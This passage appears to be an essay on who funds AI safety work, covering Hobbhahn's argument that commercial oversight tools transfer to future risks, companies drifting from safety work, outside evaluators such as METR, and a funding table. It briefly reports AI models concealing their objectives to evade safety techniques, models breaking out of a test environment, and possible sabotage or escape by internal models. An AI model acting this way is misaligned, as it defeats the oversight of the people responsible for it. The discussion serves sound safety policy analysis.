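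*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) criticises the company's strategy but also contains the most detailed defence of it. CA23 believes Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to pause and work on safety. CA23 accepts that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' practices, but expects the company's lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the research that is supposed to justify the race.

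### Hobbhahn's transfer argument

If developers do not spend enough on safety themselves, customers might fund it by buying oversight products. Whether those purchases would reduce the most severe risks depends on what Hobbhahn calls transfer, how well tools built for today's failures will work on more capable AI.

He makes two claims. First, he expects AI that can automate AI research to be a larger version of current models, trained in broadly similar ways, so today's tools for testing and monitoring models should still work on it after some changes. He adds that anyone who thinks safety depends on a theoretical breakthrough should reject the argument.

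The second claim is that the same tools can address different problems. One good monitoring method could serve both a bank that wants to stop an agent from leaking private data and a developer that wants to stop a model from scheming. Better access controls help against both dishonest employees and misaligned models. Products for a large market also give a company far more data on failures than studying rare failures would.

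Starting a business can produce more work on severe risks than spending a grant on them directly, but only if enough of the business's engineering also helps against those risks. Suppose a safety group has a $10 million grant. It can spend the money directly on severe risks, or use it to start a business that later spends $100 million on engineering. If 20% of that engineering also helps against severe risks, the business produces $20 million of relevant work, twice what the grant would have bought directly. If only 5% helps, it produces $5 million, half what the grant would have bought.

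Containment probably transfers best. An agent without access to the payroll system cannot change anyone's salary, whether it is confused or deceptive. A very capable agent might find a flaw in the barrier, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment in the summer, but the same kind of barrier is still useful.

Monitoring tools built for today's agents carry over less reliably to deceptive models. These agents mostly make visible mistakes, which a tool can learn to spot from thousands of examples, whereas a deceptive model would try to look normal. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising product but admits that nobody has yet verified in practice that it carries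 over.

### Getting pulled sideways

A company could also start with useful work and drift away from it, which Hobbhahn calls "getting pulled sideways". A firm that sells safety tests may find that developers pay more for capability tests or for environments used to train more capable models. A monitoring firm may find that customers want to use its data to improve their agents' performance. If the few frontier developers are too small a market, a firm may turn to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with severe risks.

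Each step can look sensible, because extra revenue could pay for more safety research later. Hobbhahn, whose company faces this choice, worries about motivated reasoning. He thinks founders who care about severe risks are more likely to resist. But this protection weakens if investors replace the founders or a larger company buys the business, as has happened to many AI security startups.

One reader of his essay thinks he worries too much about drift. The reader argues that successful startups often change direction, and that one that first builds a profitable business can return to working on severe risks with more money and staff. This could work if the company's owners still want to do that work. Public benefit status would allow its directors to spend profits on it but, as with Anthropic, would not require them to.

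### What customers buy and what severe risks require

Businesses mainly want protection from the failures their own AI systems can cause. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* lists the skills they need, including defence against prompt injection, monitoring for stolen data and control over what each agent may access. It argues that many of these failures appear only when a company connects a model to real data and gives it permissions, so the developer cannot remove them before sale. It cites figures showing that 70% of banking firms use AI agents in some way, while fewer than 12% describe their governance as well defined and properly funded.

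Customers' monitoring tools can do plenty of valuable work, and some of it would limit the damage from a badly behaved future model. But these tools start working only when the customer receives the model, and a developer runs its newest systems on its own computers first and may never sell them. Parekh relays an Axios report from November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models are safe to release. If one of those models sabotaged research or escaped, a monitor at a hospital or bank would be in the wrong place to stop it.

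Severe risks require checks inside the developer before it releases a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to what the company's own risk assessors have. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents.

In an early example of such access, the non-profit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The public learns more than it would from Anthropic alone, but other experts cannot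 check the reasoning. Competition between developers therefore limits what even a well-funded evaluator can share.

Scientists who want to know whether a model is deceptive may have to study its internal workings at several stages of training. Developers control most of the material they would need, so tools like Goodfire's have few buyers. Theoretical research has even fewer, and Hobbhahn thinks market feedback would harm it, because a theorist with no product would have to switch to something that sells.

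### Who would fund each kind of work

The table shows who would most likely fund each of the main kinds of safety work under each market outcome, assuming no new laws except where noted.

| Kind of work | Developers keep the profits | Models become a commodity | Oversight becomes scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from data leaks, prompt injection and faulty agents | Developers, as part of their products | Customers, through security and cloud companies | Customers, through specialist vendors and insurers |
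| Containing models inside the developer | Developers | Rich parent companies; others mainly as far as the law requires | Developers, using tools sold to many businesses |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Developers | Governments and rich parent companies | Developers, if insurers or regulators insist |
| Research on deceptive models | Developers, with some philanthropy | Philanthropy, governments and rich parent companies | Investors in a few specialist firms, with some philanthropy |
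| Independent checks inside developers | Philanthropy, and developers if they accept assessors | Governments, perhaps through a levy on AI sales | Developers, if a rule requires the checks |
| Theory of how to make advanced AI safe | Philanthropy and public research grants | Philanthropy and public research grants | Philanthropy and public research grants |
| Research on laws and international agreements | Philanthropy and governments | Philanthropy and governments | Philanthropy and governments |

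Customers have a reason to pay for the first kind of work in every column, either directly or through the price of a model. Funding for research on deceptive models is much less secure. If models become a commodity, stand-alone developers would have less money for this research, and customers would have little reason to fund it themselves.

Donors may not be able to fill that gap, because some of the largest potential gifts depend on the same profits. Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches, can give more when their shares are worth more. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, holds much of its wealth as a stake in the company. In 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, without saying how it would divide the money. A collapse in developers' profits would therefore shrink both the developers' safety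 budgets and these donors' fortunes. Governments would then be the main funder whose income does not depend on AI companies' share prices.
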